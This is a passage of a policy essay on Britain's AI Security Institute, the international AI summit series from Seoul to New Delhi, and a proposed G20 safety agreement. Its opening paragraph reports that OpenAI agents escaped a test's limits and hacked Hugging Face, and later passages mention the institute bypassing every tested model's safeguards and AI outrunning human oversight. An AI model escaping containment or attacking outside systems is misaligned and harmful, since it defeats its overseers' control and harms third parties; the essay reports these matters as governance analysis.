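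On 4 September, days before the FT's story, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, wrote to Narayan about an incident in July, when OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient or was planning statutory requirements. She also said Matt Clifford, who had helped prepare the Bletchley summit, had a clear conflict of interest because he was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency.

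The institute was not cut off for long, judging by what it could tell the prime minister that autumn. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and his office published the letter the next day. It contained AISI's measurements of how long a cyber task AI can complete on its own. Woollacott (2026) reported in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that this length had been doubling every eight months, but that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months. Woollacott also wrote that the strongest models released since then were improving even faster.

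AISI told Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). It was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could outrun people's capacity to oversee them. Burnham read that conclusion to a parliamentary committee and said he wanted a G20 agreement on AI.

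Much of the letter's evidence came from the companies. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post on the letter, lists some of it. OpenAI reported that each of its researchers now directs AI agents that do nearly six working days' worth of labour per day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic reported that AI leads 26 per cent of its research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. METR, an independent evaluator, used internal company data to estimate that models were improving about twice as fast because of this use of AI. These figures describe work inside the laboratories before there is a finished model to test, so AISI would still have to ask the companies for them even if a law guaranteed it access to every model before release.

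## Seoul, Paris and the institute's new name

Countries at Bletchley Park had planned to meet every six months, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. Britain and South Korea held the second summit almost on schedule, on 21 and 22 May 2024. The third, in Paris, came nearly nine months later, and India held the fourth a year after that. The FT's coverage of these later summits is much harder to find outside its paywall than its 2023 articles, and only a fragment of its reporting from Paris has clearly appeared in other publications.

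### Seoul: promises from companies and a network of institutes

Much of the Seoul summit took place online. Its main result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists most of them, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI, two organisations from the Middle East, and, from Asia, Naver, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. Neither China nor any Chinese company had joined the Bletchley agreement on testing.

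AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists three outcomes the companies were supposed to achieve: managing the risks of their models, being accountable for doing so, and being open with outsiders about their methods. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure risks and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

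This is a stronger promise than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, but each company would write its own framework, choose its own thresholds and judge whether its models had crossed them. The FT's criticism that February of voluntary agreements applies equally to Seoul, whether or not the paper repeated it in May.

Ten countries and the EU also agreed to work together on the science of AI safety and to link their national institutes, according to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Freshfields. The resulting International Network of AI Safety Institutes started later in 2024. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* lists its founders as Britain, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia, and adds that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own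 institutes.

It is harder to find out how much these bodies do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count organisations like AISI in ten other countries, many of them set up with British help, and attribute this partly to AISI's success. But their source is the British government's announcement of a planned network, which is better evidence of what governments intended in May 2024 than of whether ten laboratories were operating.

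### Paris: investment, and two missing signatures

France called its meeting, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, the AI Action Summit. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that France secured promises of more than €109 billion of investment over the next few years. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the final statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, the signatories included China, India, Japan and Canada, and their priorities included making AI more accessible. Infosecurity Magazine had reported at the time of the Seoul summit that Paris would settle the thresholds for dangerous AI, but the Paris statement contained none.

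The US and Britain refused to sign the declaration. The American position was clear from a speech by the vice-president, JD Vance. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported his warning that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The British position was more puzzling, since Britain had started the summit series and had persuaded both the US and China to endorse its own text 15 months earlier.

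A British spokesperson told the FT that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and was also inadequate on national security, according to CSIS. The BBC reported a brief government statement with the same two concerns. If the explanation was sincere, Britain refused to sign because it thought the text did too little, which is nearly the opposite of the American reason, a fear that governments would do too much.

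The complaint about governance is hard to accept as stated, though, because Britain called the Bletchley Declaration a landmark and it was no more practical than the Paris statement. The complaint about security is more believable, because the Bletchley text had at least discussed security threats and ministers were about to rename their institute with security in mind. Britain also had an obvious reason to avoid isolating the new Trump administration, which a spokesperson was unlikely to mention to the FT.

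### From "Safety" to "Security"

Three days after the Paris summit closed, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the new name would match what most people expected such an institute to do. Its scientists were studying whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyber attacks. They also wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control". Kyle called the loss of such control potentially catastrophic, although he had begun the speech by rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists".

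He cited some of the institute's results as reasons for urgency. The institute had got round the safeguards of every model it had tested, and in 2024 models had reached PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time. He also reassured the companies that testing was "not a barrier to market access".

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, published the same day, announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on subjects including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Even so, Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said it had concentrated on security from the start.

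Kyle's assurance does not quite fit the history. In 2023 the British Embassy in Washington had listed bias and misinformation among the risks that AISI would test for. Ten days after the speech, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on reducing discrimination by AI systems. So ministers did narrow the institute's remit, at least on paper, but they may not have cut much actual research if Hogarth's account of its priorities is right. Kyle's department lasted only until July 2026.

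No FT assessment of the new name has been found outside the paywall. FT writers could have seen it as a change of substance, a signal to Washington or little more than a label. The institute's later actions help somewhat in judging between these readings.

Apart from the new crime team, the best evidence that the institute's work changed is its testing of models from other countries. Kyle had told it to take a leading role in examining models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The AI Security Institute later compared open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, with closed ones. It found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

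The institute turned out to be more open than Kyle had suggested when he said that Britain could not discuss such results in public and would share them with allies. The work also has a practical advantage, because AISI can download an open model as soon as the developer publishes it, whereas it needs an American company's goodwill to see a closed one early.

The institute kept working on subjects that had worried people in 2023 and would have been called AI safety then. It published a large study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people, a subject not closely related to weapons or hacking. Part of its November 2026 letter to Burnham was about whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement, which is called recursive self-improvement. Burnham read that part to MPs, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

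Decent circumstantial evidence supports the view that the new name was a signal to Washington. Vance had told the Paris summit that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship". Three days later, Kyle made a point of saying that the institute's scientists were "not looking into freedom of speech", though few people in Britain had thought they were. The Trump administration removed "safety" from its own institute's name that June. None of this proves what Kyle intended, and he gave Onwurah much the same reasons he had given in Munich. If he hoped to protect the institute's standing with the Americans, it worked only for a while, since the White House still asked companies in September 2026 to let US testers go first.

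Most of the institute's research stayed the same after February 2025, with bias as the main exception, which fits the view that the new name was just a label. The name could also have been a signal to Washington, because a government that wants to please an ally without giving up its research programme might well change the name and little else.

### New Delhi, and what became of the series

India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the first in the series to take place in the Global South. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, a report for Fortune with "$200 billion boost" in its headline, described a five-day gathering of heads of state and technology executives. According to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the Indian state broadcaster, 88 countries and international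 organisations endorsed the declaration. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91, perhaps because some endorsed it late. The declaration calls for countries to share the benefits of AI fairly and to respect one another's sovereignty.

The US endorsed this declaration a year after refusing to sign the one in Paris. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) notes that American officials also used the event to promote exports of American chips, cloud services and models. Brookings concluded that the US may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global institutions for AI.

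The FT's view of the New Delhi summit is as hard to establish as its view of the Seoul one, so readers without a subscription cannot properly trace how its opinion of the series changed. In 2023 it welcomed the turn towards practical matters. From 2024, the FT stories that other outlets repeated were mostly about AISI and its access to models, and much less about the summits. The paper may have lost interest in the summits, or its stories about the institute may just have contained more news.

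The money that France and India announced supports the view that the summits faded into trade fairs, as does the change in their titles from "safety" to "action" and then "impact". Stronger support comes from how little governments asked of AI developers after Seoul, where companies had promised to hold back any model they could not make safe. The statements from Paris and New Delhi added nothing comparable. More countries endorsed them, but they were easier to sign because they required less of signatories.

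Bello, Xue and colleagues make the best case for the series in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. They credit it with the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul commitments and Bengio's scientific report, achievements they attribute to its unusual format, regular schedule and ability to get concrete commitments from governments and companies. The scientific report has been useful to ministers. Kyle relied on it in Munich, and again in his letter to Onwurah, when he warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. But all three achievements began at Bletchley or Seoul, and Bello and colleagues themselves want to replace the improvised sequence of meetings with something more formal.

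The case also rests on the national institutes. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that after AISI tested Claude Mythos in April 2026, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from it. She promised Britain would publish advice on evaluating models at the institutes' meeting in July. In October, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes to share information on the risks and abilities of frontier AI. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says they were still "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which is modest progress more than two years after Seoul.

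Both descriptions of the series are partly right, but for different years. The first two summits produced the company promises and the network, and the next two mostly drew investment and a wider membership. AISI, the strongest of the institutes, also owes less to the summits than this case implies, because Sunak had announced it before the Bletchley meeting began. The summits did give it foreign partners and companies that had promised to cooperate.

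### Taking safety to the G20

British ministers now want an agreement on AI safety through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact", which would call for incident reporting, independent safety checks and the ability for people to intervene in AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). These proposals are closer to the concerns of 2023 than anything in the Paris or New Delhi statements.

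Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for Chatham House, supports using the presidency this way. He argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails against losing control of increasingly powerful AI, but needs the US and China on board. Nine months earlier, another Chatham House paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), had warned that international AI governance was "at risk of failure" and that governments might not cooperate until there was a crisis. The December proposal is more hopeful, though it depends on the two governments hardest to bring together.

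An advantage of the G20 is that both of them are already members. But Russia, which was not at Bletchley, is also a member, and the group works by consensus, so any member can block a text. American support for the New Delhi declaration suggests that Washington might sign something voluntary, but independent safety checks would require more of American companies than that declaration did.

The choice of forum also affects British law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before introducing dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight. The bill that Kyle had promised for 2025 is therefore on hold until the G20.
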